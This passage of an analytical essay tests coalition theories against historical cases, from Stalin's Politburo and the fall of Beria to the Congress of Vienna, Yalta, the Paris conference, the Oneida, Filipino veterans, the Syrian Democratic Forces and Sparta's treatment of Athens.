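Acemoglu and colleagues apply the first prediction to the purges of the late 1930s. They argue that the suicides of Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze upset the balance and opened the way to a wave of executions. Tomsky's suicide is a problem for this reading because the purge led to it. He had been out of the Politburo for six years when he shot himself in August 1936, after defendants at the trial of Zinoviev and Kamenev had named him. Ordzhonikidze, who died in February 1937, is a better example because he was still a member and had tried to protect his officials from arrest.

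Their next example is the death of Andrei Zhdanov in 1948, after which his rivals Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria moved against his associates. One full member of the Politburo, Nikolai Voznesensky, was shot in 1950. The five-member example implies that Stalin should then have removed everyone, but he did not. One likely reason is that he needed people to run the country, whereas the survivors in the model only divide a prize.

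Historians also disagree about how far Stalin's colleagues could restrain him. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of his last decade to support the view that even he could not act without building a temporary coalition. In October 1952 he denounced Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan before the party's Central Committee, yet both survived, and Acemoglu and colleagues credit the other members with blocking a trial. At the same meeting, however, Stalin replaced the Politburo with a body of 25, and his colleagues had no idea how he had chosen the names, which suggests that he did not need their consent. He died five months later, so nobody can know whether Molotov and Mikoyan would have remained safe.

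### The fall of Beria

The model's best example is the power struggle after Stalin's death in March 1953. Beria took charge of the police and the security service, while Malenkov became head of the government. Army officers arrested Beria at a leadership meeting on 26 June, and he was shot in December. Egorov and Sonin assign a power of 10 to Beria, 5 to Nikolai Bulganin, 4 to Malenkov and 3 to Nikita Khrushchev. With those numbers, Beria is too strong for anyone to ally with safely, which would explain why Malenkov, his former ally, joined the plot against him.

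The result depends on the numbers, which were chosen by people who already knew the outcome. Suppose that becoming head of the government raised Malenkov's power from 4 to 9. The four men's powers would then be 3, 5, 9 and 10. Beria would no longer outweigh Malenkov and Khrushchev together, so the three of them could form a stable coalition and remove Bulganin. A historian in March 1953 could have defended either set of numbers, and the choice would have reversed the prediction about Beria.

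A simpler explanation is that Beria's colleagues may have united against him out of fear. He commanded the secret police and knew what each of them had done under Stalin, so anyone might have feared him, however power was divided among them. Because fear and the coalition model both predict that the others would unite against him, his fall is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Later events do help to separate them. In the model, the three who remained should have left one another alone. But Malenkov lost his post as head of the government in February 1955. In June 1957 he, Molotov and others won a majority in the leadership for removing Khrushchev, who appealed to the larger Central Committee and had them removed instead. Bulganin, who had sided against Khrushchev, lost his post the following year. Khrushchev's power had probably grown, which could reconcile these events with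 the model, but then the original numbers did not predict much. Egorov and Sonin themselves warn against mistaking a convenient game among a few individuals for a description of a real dictatorship.

The leaders who lost in 1957 also survived. Malenkov, for example, went to manage a power station in Kazakhstan. Once defeat no longer meant death, leaders had less reason to fear being next and may have been readier to take sides against one another.

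Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who had helped to arrest Beria, fits the claim about junior partners better than Beria does. In June 1957 he backed Khrushchev against the majority of the leadership, and the army flew Central Committee members to Moscow for the deciding vote. Khrushchev made him a full member of the leadership, then dismissed him four months later. Khrushchev no longer needed Zhukov, but he also had a reason to fear him, because Zhukov had just shown that the army could decide who ruled.

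## The great-power alliances of 1815, 1918 and 1945

Stalin was also one of the three main partners in the coalition that defeated Germany in 1945. Riker based his conclusion about the winners of total wars on that coalition's break-up and on the aftermath of the victories of 1815 and 1918.

### Quarrels among the winners

Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Russia and Prussia nine months after the four allies had defeated Napoleon together. The allies forced him to abdicate in April 1814 and met at Vienna that autumn to redraw the map of Europe. Tsar Alexander I wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted Saxony, whose king had sided with Napoleon. According to King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna*, Britain and Austria feared a dominant Russia in alliance with a growing Prussia. The French representative, Talleyrand, saw a chance to win his defeated country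 a place among the great powers and proposed a treaty of mutual defence. Britain, Austria and France signed it on 3 January 1815.

But the quarrel ended within weeks. By mid-February Alexander had accepted a little less of Poland, and Prussia had settled for part of Saxony. Napoleon then escaped from Elba, and on 25 March the four allies signed a new treaty against him. According to the English text in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 May 1815 vol 31 cc303-6*, each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to stop fighting unless all four agreed. Napoleon found a copy of the January treaty in Paris and sent it to Alexander, who stayed with his allies anyway.

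The winners had reached their compromise before Napoleon escaped, and they renewed their alliance in November 1815, after beating him again. This counts against the argument that the enemy's return saved the coalition, which would fit Riker's theory. Schroeder (1986), in *19th-Century International System*, finds the number of problems diplomats settled more notable than the near absence of wars in Europe at the time.

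The coalition that won in November 1918 had already lost Russia, whose new Bolshevik government made peace with Germany in March. The United States withdrew soon after the victory. President Woodrow Wilson had shaped the peace terms, but the Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles. France had dropped its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany partly in return for American and British promises to defend France. The American promise never took effect, and the British promise lapsed because it depended on the American one.

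Britain and France also quarrelled over reparations, the 132 billion gold marks that the winners demanded from Germany for war damage. When Germany fell behind on payments, the British wanted to give it more time, but in January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

The quarrel after 1945 went much further. Within two years American and Soviet leaders were treating each other as adversaries, and they continued to for four decades.

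### Davis's five victories

Davis added two wars to Riker's three and checked whether the winners of each balanced against a former ally and whether they quarreled over the spoils. He argued mainly against balance-of-power theorists such as Kenneth Waltz, who expect states to combine against whichever power is strongest, even if it was recently an ally.

| Defeated power | What the winners disagreed about | Davis's explanation |
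|---|---|---|
| France, 1814–15 | How harshly to treat France | The allies put a stable Europe ahead of their separate gains |
| Russia, 1855–56 | Austria's occupation of Moldavia and Wallachia, now in Romania | Napoleon III wanted to promote nationalism there, and the British public disliked Austria |
| Denmark, 1864 | Who would control Schleswig and Holstein | Prussia and Austria were really contesting the leadership of Germany |
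| Germany, 1918 | How to collect reparations | Britain and France had the same aim but disagreed about the means |
| Germany, 1945 | Free elections in eastern Europe | The winners had incompatible ideas about how to organise Europe |

Davis found no case in which the winners fell out over the spoils because they feared unequal gains. Even after 1945, when balancing did occur, he thought much of the allies' behaviour contradicted the theory. In his view, victors fall out when they cannot agree on the principles of the new order.

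Davis is persuasive about Britain and France after 1918. If the British had feared French domination of Europe, they would have resisted the occupation of the Ruhr, but they stood by. A new payment scheme, the Dawes Plan, eased the dispute in 1924. The next year Britain, France and Germany joined four other states in the Locarno agreements, under which Germany accepted its border with France. He also cites *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis 1985), which argues that a major war can make lasting cooperation easier because it discredits war as a tool of policy.

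America's withdrawal meets neither of Davis's two criteria, because the United States did not balance against France or dispute its share of the spoils. But it stopped cooperating, which is a kind of break-up. The withdrawal gives little support to Riker's argument, because the strongest member chose to leave and the others did not push it out to enlarge their own shares.

The wars that ended in 1856 and 1864 fit Davis's argument less well. After the Crimean War, Britain, France and Austria signed a joint guarantee of the peace in April 1856. Three years later, as Davis concedes in a note, France went to war in northern Italy with Austria, a fellow winner. France was helping Sardinia, a weaker winner that had sent 15,000 troops to the Crimea, and Sardinia gained Lombardy from Austria.

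After defeating Denmark, Prussia and Austria agreed in August 1865 to take one duchy each. Davis treats this as proof that they could divide the spoils, although he admits that both were playing for time and that Prussia got the more useful share. In April 1866 Prussia allied with Italy against Austria, and war followed in June. Recruiting a partner against a recent ally looks like balancing by Davis's own standard. He could answer that Prussia wanted to expand rather than protect itself, but that distinction matters much less for deciding whether the winners stayed together than for testing Waltz's theory.

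A cruder test is whether any of the victorious great powers fought each other within four years. They did after the wars against Russia and Denmark, but not after Riker's three total wars. His argument implies the reverse, since he thought total victory made winners turn on each other. His three cases look like break-ups largely because he counted quarrels that the winners later settled, at least in 1815 and the 1920s.

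Riker could argue that his reasoning applies only when victory removes the loser from the contest, which it did not do in two of his own cases. The winners let France keep its borders of 1790 and left Germany largely intact in 1919, so they still had a former enemy to worry about. They destroyed the enemy's government and occupied its whole territory only in 1945, which was also the only time the coalition split for good. Davis's finding that 1945 is the exception therefore damages Riker's use of history more than his theory. But it leaves the theory resting on a single case, which has other explanations.

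Five victories are also too few to show how often winners fall out. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, 26 coalitions have won wars since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later fought each other.

### From Yalta to the division of Germany

The three main allies knew well before the end of the war that they wanted different things from the peace. In December 1941, Stalin told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that he wanted more territory and a sphere of influence. President Franklin Roosevelt hoped that four "policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, would keep order together. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wanted to restore France as a great power and opposed dividing Germany. In October 1944 he also tried to make a private bargain with Stalin that divided influence over several Balkan countries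 by percentage.

When the three leaders met at Yalta in Crimea in February 1945, the Soviet army already held most of eastern Europe. They promised to help the liberated countries hold free elections, but the western leaders could not enforce that promise. In Poland, where Stalin had installed a government dominated by communists, they agreed to broaden the government and hold "free and unfettered elections" as soon as possible. They did not set a date or give outsiders the power to supervise the vote, and Stalin could decide for himself which Polish politicians counted as democratic.

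Roosevelt was still asking for Soviet help at Yalta. He expected a long war against Japan and offered Stalin gains in Manchuria and around the Sea of Okhotsk if he joined it. Davis takes this as evidence that the Americans were not trying to limit Soviet power, and he thinks they would also have accepted Soviet control of the Baltic states and a new Polish border. In the autumn of 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went further and was willing to let Moscow set the limits of eastern Europe's foreign and defence policies, as long as it allowed free elections, open trade and foreign journalists.

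Stalin would not accept those conditions. By the time of the Clifford–Elsey report, prepared for President Harry Truman in 1946, the administration had concluded that the Soviets were breaching their obligations. Davis leaves open whether they had broken the Yalta agreement or honestly understood it differently.

The victors divided Germany with less trouble because they had agreed on occupation zones before it surrendered. At Potsdam, in the summer of 1945, they decided that each power would take its reparations mainly from its own zone, which made it harder to run the country as one economy. The British and Americans merged their zones in 1947, and two German states followed in 1949. The victors had shared the spoils before they quarreled, and the quarrel then made the division lasting, whereas Riker and the balance-of-power theorists expected winners to quarrel because they could not share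 the spoils.

### Churchill's choice and the causes of the split

By March 1945 Churchill wanted the Americans to join him in confronting Stalin over Poland, Hungary and Romania. Davis points out that this counts against Waltz's theory, which predicts that a weaker state will join the weaker side. Churchill chose the United States, the strongest of the three allies, over the Soviet Union. Riker's ranking of three-member contests also fails here, because it favours a coalition of the two smaller members against the largest.

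Davis explains Britain's choice by its fear for its values, but geography would have favored the same choice. The Soviet army was in the middle of Germany, while the American army was expected to go home across an ocean. Stephen Walt argues that states respond to threats rather than to strength alone, and that a threat depends partly on distance and perceived intentions. By that standard, Churchill was balancing against the greater threat. Britain also needed American money, so it had little reason to side with Stalin.

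Davis tries to separate ideology from power by asking whether there would have been a Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a well-established liberal democracy. He doubts it, because he cannot see such a country manipulating elections across eastern Europe or seizing East Germany's industry. He may be right, but a democratic Russia that had lost more than 20 million people after an invasion from the west might still have insisted on a friendly government in Poland. It might have used milder methods, and perhaps the Americans could have accepted them.

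Ideology alone cannot explain the timing of the split. Stalin's government was just as communist in 1942 as in 1946, but Germany had stopped being a danger in between. This fits well with one of Davis's own hypotheses, that allies' ideological differences matter more once the common threat recedes. The allies fell out because they disagreed over how to govern Europe, and victory made it possible for them to do so. Riker was right about the effect of victory, but his theory explains little about the disagreement.

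Shared principles do not always hold victors together, either. Prussia and Austria fell out even though both were conservative German monarchies. China and Vietnam were both communist, but they fought a war in 1979, four years after the Vietnamese communists won the Vietnam War with Chinese help. Walt lists China and Vietnam among the victors that fell out, but Davis's study stops at 1945 and so does not cover them.

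### Poland and the smaller allies

Britain guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and went to war when Germany invaded it that September. The Soviet Union invaded from the east two weeks later. The Polish government escaped and eventually settled in London. By 1945 about 200,000 Polish soldiers were serving under western command, and others fought in an army that Stalin raised.

The Poles lost their independence in stages. At Tehran in late 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt privately accepted Stalin's claim to eastern Poland without telling the Polish government in London. In March 1945 the Soviet secret police invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to talks and arrested them. In July, two months after Germany's surrender, Britain and the United States dropped the London government and recognised the one Stalin had sponsored, to which he had added a few outsiders. The new rulers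 rigged the election of January 1947. By then Poland had lost nearly half of its pre-war territory to the Soviet Union and received a smaller area of Germany in exchange.

Poland was a junior partner on the winning side and still met disaster, but not because victory had made it useless to its patrons. Churchill and Roosevelt gave way to Stalin over Poland's border about seventeen months before Germany surrendered, because they needed the Soviet army far more than the Polish one. In February 1945 they also wanted Soviet help against Japan. Victory did make it easier to drop the Polish government in London, but Churchill had no good way to save it. In May 1945 he had his military planners study an attack on the Soviet forces, and they warned of a long and costly war.

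Stalin's motives also predated the victory. He had taken eastern Poland in 1939 under an agreement with Hitler, and he broke off relations with the Polish government-in-exile in London in 1943. Defeating Germany gave him the chance to control the rest of Poland, whose plains had been an invasion route into Russia.

Romania, Hungary and Bulgaria had been allied with Germany, and like Poland they ended up with communist governments under Soviet control. Finland, which had also fought beside Germany, lost territory and had to pay reparations but kept its elected government. Being on the winning side therefore did little to protect Poland. The position of the Soviet army and how badly Stalin wanted the country mattered much more.

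Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands recovered their independence and their elected governments. British and American troops had liberated most of their territory, and neither Britain nor the United States wanted to rule them. Soviet troops entered the far north of Norway in 1944 but left the next year. The growing quarrel with Moscow gave the Americans a new reason to support these countries, through economic aid and later NATO.

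The same quarrel hurt Czechoslovakia. American and Soviet troops both left in late 1945, and the country held a free election the following May. The Communists won the largest share of the vote and governed with other parties. In 1947 Stalin forbade the government to join the American aid programme, and in February 1948 the Communists seized full control. The western powers could not protect a small ally on the Soviet side of the line without risking a war. The model of three rival allies, in which the middle one protects the weakest out of fear of the strongest, does not account for geography.

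## Smaller allies at peace conferences and local forces after the war

The smaller winners of the First World War fared as unevenly as those of the Second. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Romania gained enough land to roughly double in size, while China failed to recover a Chinese port and railway that Germany had controlled. Italy did better than China but gained less than it had expected.

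### Italy and the Treaty of London

Italy's prime minister sat with the American, British and French leaders who made the main decisions in Paris, but Italy was clearly the weakest of the four countries. It had stayed neutral in 1914, despite its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, and had let both sides bid for its help. In the secret Treaty of London, signed on 26 April 1915, Britain, France and Russia promised it the Austro-Hungarian territories of Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste, Istria and northern Dalmatia. They also offered the Albanian port of Vlorë, the Dodecanese islands in the Aegean, a zone around Antalya in southern Turkey and possibly some land in Africa. Italy attacked Austria-Hungary a month later, and more than 350,000 Italian soldiers died on that front.

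Italy had to fight before receiving what it had been promised, so it faced the usual commitment problem. But the promise began to weaken before the allies had won. In 1917 the British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, told American officials that giving Slavic lands to Italy would only cause more trouble. In January 1918 President Wilson, whose country had never signed the treaty, called for an Italian border along "clearly recognizable lines of nationality". The nationalist poet Gabriele D'Annunzio coined the phrase "mutilated victory" to warn about what the allies might do, in a newspaper article of 24 October 1918, almost three months before the conference opened.

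In Paris, Prime Minister Vittorio Orlando asked for the land promised in the treaty and also for Fiume, an Adriatic port that the treaty had not given to Italy. Italy could claim Fiume on grounds of nationality because many Italians lived there, but that argument gave it very little case for Dalmatia, where most people were Slavs and Italy's claim rested on the treaty. Britain and France were willing to honour the treaty but not to add Fiume. Wilson opposed Italy's claims to both Dalmatia and Fiume because Italy was already gaining many German speakers and Slavs.

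On 23 April 1919 Wilson bypassed Orlando and appealed directly to the Italian people, and Orlando left Paris the next day. The other leaders continued without him and agreed to let Greek troops land at Smyrna, on a Turkish coast that Italy wanted. Orlando returned about two weeks later, having gained nothing by leaving, and he lost office in June.

That September D'Annunzio marched into Fiume with about 2,600 men and held it for more than a year. In November 1920, Italy settled the border directly with the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes (later Yugoslavia) at Rapallo. Italy took all of Istria, the Dalmatian town of Zara and a few islands, and the kingdom took the rest of Dalmatia. Fiume became a free state, which Italy annexed in 1924.

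Historians disagree about whether Italy's allies cheated it, but the allies did not carry out all of the treaty they had signed. Britain and France took most of Germany's African colonies and gave Italy only modest additions to its colonies in Libya and the Horn of Africa. Italy did not end up with the zone around Antalya either, though mainly because Turkish nationalists won a war of their own.

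Many historians nevertheless regard the mutilated victory as largely a political myth. Italy gained Trento, Trieste and a border on the Brenner Pass, which brought over 200,000 German speakers under its rule despite Wilson's principle. It no longer needed Dalmatia to protect it from the Austro-Hungarian navy, because Austria-Hungary had collapsed. It also became a permanent member of the Council of the League of Nations. Italy had also been slow to keep its side of the bargain, waiting until August 1916 to declare war on Germany.

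Historians also disagree about how much the grievance helped Fascism. Gaetano Salvemini thought that Fascism had grown and triumphed on the myth of the mutilated victory, while Emilio Gentile and Paolo Soave think the myth played only a minor part in Fascism's origins. Neither view settles whether the grievance was justified.

Much of the disagreement about the settlement comes from using different baselines. Italy gained a great deal compared with 1914, but less than the treaty had promised. The shortfall in Africa fits the claim about junior partners fairly well, because Britain and France kept the spoils once they no longer needed the Italian army. The shortfall in Dalmatia fits it less well, because Wilson had promised Italy nothing, and Britain and France now depended on American money and goodwill.

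### Other claims in Paris

| Junior partner | What its allies had promised | Who held the land in 1919 | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Northern Dalmatia | Italy | Zara and a few islands |
| China | Nothing about Shandong | Japan | Nothing until 1922, when Japan agreed to leave |
| Hashemite Arabs | Independence within disputed limits | Britain and the Arabs, in inland Syria | Thrones elsewhere, after France had taken Syria |
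| Romania | Transylvania and other Austro-Hungarian land | Romania, in most of Transylvania | Transylvania, Bukovina, Bessarabia and part of the Banat |
| Serbia | Bosnia and part of the Adriatic coast | Serbia and local Slav councils | The leading place in a much larger kingdom |

China entered the war in August 1917, and about 140,000 Chinese labourers worked for the allies in France. But Japan had captured the German port of Qingdao, in Shandong province, in 1914. Early in 1917 Britain secretly promised to support Japan's claim to Germany's rights there because it wanted Japanese naval help. France made a similar promise. China's government weakened its case in 1918 by accepting Japan's position in return for loans.

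Wilson sympathised with China but gave way to Japan at the end of April 1919, a week after defying Orlando. Japan was threatening to stay out of the League of Nations, and Wilson feared losing another power after the Italians had left. Orlando's walk-out may therefore have done more harm to China than to Wilson.

The Hashemites, the family that governed Mecca, rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1916. Britain had promised in letters to support Arab independence, within limits that the two sides later interpreted differently, but it had also agreed to let France dominate Syria. Prince Faisal's Arab troops helped take Damascus in October 1918, and he governed there while British soldiers remained. Britain withdrew them late in 1919, and in July 1920 a French army drove him out. Britain then made Faisal king of Iraq and put his brother Abdullah in charge of Transjordan. Britain did little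 to help their father, Hussein, who lost Mecca to Ibn Saud in 1924.

Romania had a poor record as an ally. It joined the war in August 1916, lost much of its territory within months, and made a separate peace in May 1918, which gave the allies grounds to treat their promises to it as void. It re-entered the war one day before the armistice with Germany. Its army then occupied Transylvania and, in August 1919, Budapest, where a communist government had just collapsed. The great powers objected to the occupation of Budapest, but they wanted a barrier against Bolshevism and had few troops to send. Serbia had been more dependable. Its army retreated across Albania in 1915 and fought its way home in 1918.

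Troops on the ground explain more of these results than Wilson's principles do. The principle of nationality favoured the Chinese and the Syrian Arabs, but it did not help them. Romania, Serbia, Japan and France all gained land that their soldiers held or could take. Italy is the exception. Its troops occupied much of the Dalmatian coast, but Italy gave most of it up, partly because it relied on American credit. The great powers' need for allies helped Romania but hurt China and Faisal, because Britain needed Japan and France more.

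Weakness alone doesn't explain which allies lost out. Romania and Serbia were weaker than Italy but gained more for their size. They mostly claimed Austro-Hungarian land that no great power wanted for itself, while China and Faisal wanted land that a stronger ally also claimed. The winners had plenty of land to share from a collapsed empire, although Riker argued that total victory leaves winners nobody to take from. Five cases can only suggest a pattern, especially when the analyst already knows the results.

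### Victory and withdrawal

Great powers also recruit local allies, such as militias, colonial troops and indigenous nations, who have little or no voice in the peace. The best-known cases of abandonment followed a defeat or a withdrawal. The harkis were Algerians who fought for France against the independence movement. When Algeria became independent in 1962, France disarmed many of them and brought only a minority to safety. By many estimates, reprisals killed tens of thousands. In Laos, the CIA had supported an army of Hmong, a highland people. As the communists took over in 1975, American aircraft flew out only about 2,500 people, mainly officers and their families. As the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States evacuated many Afghans but left behind tens of thousands who had worked with it.

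These cases do not test the claim about junior partners, because the local forces' enemies took power. The sponsor had no winning coalition to shrink and no spoils to withhold, and the enemy did most of the harm. The cases show that a sponsor may do little for people it no longer needs. But a sponsor that has lost control of a country may also be unable to protect them, so its failure is weaker evidence of its motives. That explanation fits France least well, since its army was undefeated and could have evacuated more of the harkis.

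A sponsor that wins can usually keep its promises to local allies if it wants to, so victories are a better test of its willingness than defeats. Some local allies did well, such as the Tlaxcalans, who helped Spain conquer Mexico. The Oneida, the Filipino soldiers of the Second World War and the Syrian Democratic Forces lost out, but we can't tell from these well-known cases how often such allies do.

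### The Oneida after 1783

The Oneida had their own reasons to prefer the Americans. The National Park Service reports that the British had pressed them for land in 1768 and had also refused them a blacksmith. During the war, raiders destroyed the Oneida's main village, and by the end most of the Oneida were refugees. The peace treaty of 1783 contained no terms for American Indian allies, according to the National Park Service's *Treaty and Land Transaction of 1784*. The Oneida therefore had to rely on a separate American promise, made in 1784, that they would keep the lands they lived on.

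A month before that promise, New York State sent its own commissioners to ask the Oneida about the boundaries of their land. According to *Land of the Oneidas*, the commissioners said they wanted to know "in order to prevent any Intrusions thereupon". By June 1785 the state had bought a tract in the south that includes present-day Binghamton. In 1788 it bought most of the rest, after telling some Oneida leaders that the transfer was only a lease.

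New York said it could make treaties with the Oneida itself because they lived within its borders. The National Park Service's *State of New York Treaties and Land Transactions* adds that the state gave veterans of the Revolutionary War interests in land from the Oneida and their neighbours, so it rewarded its own soldiers partly at the expense of people who had fought beside them.

The historian Oberg argues that the early federal government was too weak to control local people determined to seize Indian land in New York or the South. This weakness explains the 1780s better than the 1790s. In 1790, Congress banned purchases of Indian land made without federal approval. In the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, the United States acknowledged New York's earlier purchases and promised to protect the land that remained. It broke that promise too, although by then it had a stronger constitution and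 a law to enforce.

The Oneida remained useful for decades and fought on the American side again in the War of 1812. New York State kept buying their land anyway, eventually in lots as small as 75 acres, and most of the Oneida moved to Wisconsin or Ontario. In the 1820s the state built the Erie Canal across land that had recently been their reservation. The value of their land therefore contributed more to their losses than any decline in their usefulness. So did their position: surrounded by American settlements, they could no longer credibly threaten to withhold their help or change sides.

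### Filipino soldiers and the Rescission Act

The United States still ruled the Philippines when President Roosevelt called the islands' army into American service in July 1941. *Dismantling Rights* (Quisumbing King, 2023) identifies at least sixteen occasions, some before the war, that suggested Filipino soldiers could expect American benefits or a fast route to citizenship. In 1942 General Douglas MacArthur promised everyone under his command equal pay regardless of nationality. According to a statement to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Veterans' Administration officials believed the soldiers were eligible for full benefits until Congress changed the law.

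The soldiers fought the Japanese invasion until their army surrendered in May 1942, and many Filipinos then fought on as guerrillas. By the lowest estimate, more than 200,000 Filipinos who served did not receive the benefits.

Congress passed the Rescission Act on 18 February 1946, six months after the war ended and less than five months before the Philippines became independent. Under the act, service in these forces did not count as active American service for veterans' benefits. The veterans kept compensation for injuries and deaths caused by their service, at half the American rate. They lost access to education, job training, general medical care and the fast route to citizenship. Franco Arcebal, a guerrilla whom the Japanese had captured and tortured, learned of this more than forty years later, when a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles refused to treat him.

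Legislators and officials gave several reasons. Senator Kenneth McKellar objected that Filipinos "are not American citizens at all". He said once that they might cost the country $20 billion, and another time that the cost would be two or three billion. Senator Carl Hayden argued that the benefits suited American living standards and that roads and ports would do Filipinos more good than cash. General Omar Bradley, who ran the Veterans' Administration, suggested that the Philippines take over the cost after independence, and said that his agency could not send enough staff.

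Lower living costs might justify smaller pensions, but they do not explain why Congress withdrew training and the route to citizenship. The staffing problems were probably real, though the agency already had offices in the Philippines. President Truman approved the bill but objected to this rider, which was attached to $200 million for the Philippine army's pay. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1946), he acknowledged practical difficulties but said the law did not release the United States from its "moral obligation" to the veterans. That May he sent Congress a bill to restore some benefits, according to the Truman Library, and in July 1947 he was still asking for more (Truman, 1947).

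Victory and independence came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Quisumbing King emphasises independence, because it let officials treat the soldiers' earned benefits as foreign aid. But a 1934 law had already provided for Philippine independence, so the officials who made the wartime promises knew it was coming. They also made those promises when they needed soldiers, a need that had ended by 1946.

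Other colonial soldiers kept their benefits, which suggests that victory alone does not explain the cuts. Bradley did not propose similar cuts for Puerto Ricans, who were already American citizens and were not about to become independent. Congress also spared the long-standing Philippine Scouts, Filipinos who served in the US Army itself. It cut off the Filipinos it could most easily describe as foreigners or as soldiers of another army.

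Congress restored a route to citizenship in 1990. In 2009, after most of the men had died, it offered one-time payments of $15,000 to veterans who were American citizens and $9,000 to those who were not.

### The Syrian Democratic Forces

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) were a Kurdish-led alliance that formed in 2015 and became the main American partner against Islamic State in Syria. They captured the group's last territory there in March 2019 and then guarded thousands of its fighters and their families. At one point they controlled about a quarter of Syria. The United States gave them weapons and air support but did not promise them autonomy, and in 2017 an American official publicly called the partnership temporary.

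In October 2019, only seven months after the victory, President Trump moved American troops away from part of the Turkish border, and Turkey invaded SDF territory. The United States did not shed the SDF at that point, however. Several hundred American soldiers stayed in Syria, and the partnership lasted another six years, because Washington still needed someone to guard the prisoners and hunt the remaining Islamic State fighters, and it had no other suitable partner.

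After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former Islamist insurgent leader, formed close ties with Washington and joined the international coalition against Islamic State in late 2025. The Associated Press' *Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces group says it has dissolved* (2026) reports that government forces took most of the SDF's territory in January 2026. On 18 January the two sides signed an agreement under which the SDF would hand over oil fields, dams, border crossings and prisons, and its fighters would join the national army.

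Two days later the American envoy, Tom Barrack, said, more openly than sponsors usually do, that the SDF's role as the main ground force against Islamic State had largely expired because Damascus could now take over. Kurdistan24's *US Signals End of SDF Era, Urges Them to Join Damascus* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was helping with the change rather than prolonging a separate role for the SDF.

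The SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced its dissolution on 25 August, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026). *How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF's dissolution* (Oweis, 2026) cites sources who said prolonged American pressure had made it futile to continue. If they are right, the United States helped Damascus dispossess an American ally.

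The outcome for the Kurds is less clear. News' *US envoy says YPG/SDF anti-ISIS role largely expired as Syria assumes control* (2026) quotes Barrack as saying that the agreement gave them a role in government "far beyond the semi-autonomy" they had held during the civil war. That is hard to accept, since they lost their army and most of the territory it controlled. But al-Sharaa issued a decree that made Kurdish an official language and restored citizenship to tens of thousands of people, according to the Associated Press. Khaama Press' *Syria's Kurdish-Led SDF Dissolves, Joins State Army After Deal With al-Sharaa* reports that a Kurdish commander became a deputy defence minister in March. These gains may not be secure, since Aldroubi's *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (2026) reported in August that Kurdish rights were not yet in the constitution.

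The SDF's history fits the idea that junior partners are dropped when they are no longer needed better than the idea that they are dropped because the coalition has won. The United States kept the SDF as a partner for almost seven years after they captured Islamic State's last territory, and dropped them when the new government in Damascus could do the same work. If Assad had remained in power, Washington would probably still have needed them.

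## Keeping a defeated enemy as a counterweight

A junior partner that expects its allies to drop it once they no longer need its help has a reason to want the common enemy to survive. The surviving enemy would be a counterweight that stops the strongest partner from doing as it likes. Kenneth Waltz warned, in a passage that Davis quotes, that victory can put a coalition's weaker members "at the mercy of the stronger ones". By this reasoning, a junior partner should prefer a limited victory, much as humans might prefer a lasting rivalry between AI blocs to the triumph of one of them.

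### How much of the enemy to leave

Take again the allies A, B and C, with strengths of 30, 16 and 8. If they destroy their enemy, A is stronger than B and C combined and, in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, removes both. Suppose instead that the war stops early, and the enemy keeps some of its strength and can then make deals with the others like any other player.

| Enemy's remaining strength | A against all the others | Result in the model |
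|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 to 29 | A removes everyone else |
| 7 | 30 to 31 | All four survive |
| 10 | 30 to 34 | B, C and the old enemy remove A |

When the enemy keeps 7 units, A cannot win alone. B, C and the enemy will not unite against A, because once A was defeated, B would have 16 units against their combined 15 and could remove both C and the enemy. Nobody can safely join A either, so nothing happens. When the enemy keeps 10 units, B no longer outweighs C and the enemy together, so the three can safely combine against A.

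The allies therefore want different endings to the war. B and C are safe if the enemy keeps 7 or 10 units, but A does best by fighting on until the enemy has almost nothing. B and C cannot prevent this just by withdrawing, since A can finish off such a weak enemy without them. They would have to change sides and defend the enemy.

A surviving enemy can also help the junior partner, C, without allying with C, because A will value C's help more if A expects another war. In counts of war-winning coalitions, the victors also stayed at peace with each other more often when a strong enemy survived. But C gains little if the enemy threatens C more than it threatens A, because C then depends on A's protection.

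### Strong partners who spared an enemy

Sparta and its allies defeated Athens in 404 BC, after 27 years of war. Thebes and Corinth, two of the leading allies, wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, kept the spoils for itself and put Athens under a brutal oligarchy, the Thirty Tyrants. Sparta soon added a garrison of 700 men and made Athens pay for it.

The Spartans said that they would not enslave a city that had served Greece so well against the Persians. Another explanation is that they wanted a check on Thebes, which would have had no strong neighbour without Athens. Polyaenus, who collected military stratagems in the second century AD, more than 500 years after these events, attributes this argument to Lysander, the Spartan commander who won the war. But according to Lumen Learning's course text, Lysander and King Agis wanted to destroy Athens, and a more moderate group under Pausanias,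 Sparta's other king, opposed them. The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is poor.

If this is right, the strongest ally was using the enemy against a junior partner, which is the reverse of the strategy that would help juniors. Thebes also had a sensible reason for its vote, because an Athens under Sparta's control would bring Spartan power close to the Theban border.

Thebes soon changed its policy. It sheltered Athenian democrats, who returned and overthrew the Thirty in 403. In 395 it went to war against Sparta, its former leader, alongside Corinth, Argos and a recovering Athens, the city it had voted to destroy. By the time the war ended in 387 or 386, Sparta had given up hope of taking over Athens' naval empire, although Persian money and ships were a major reason.

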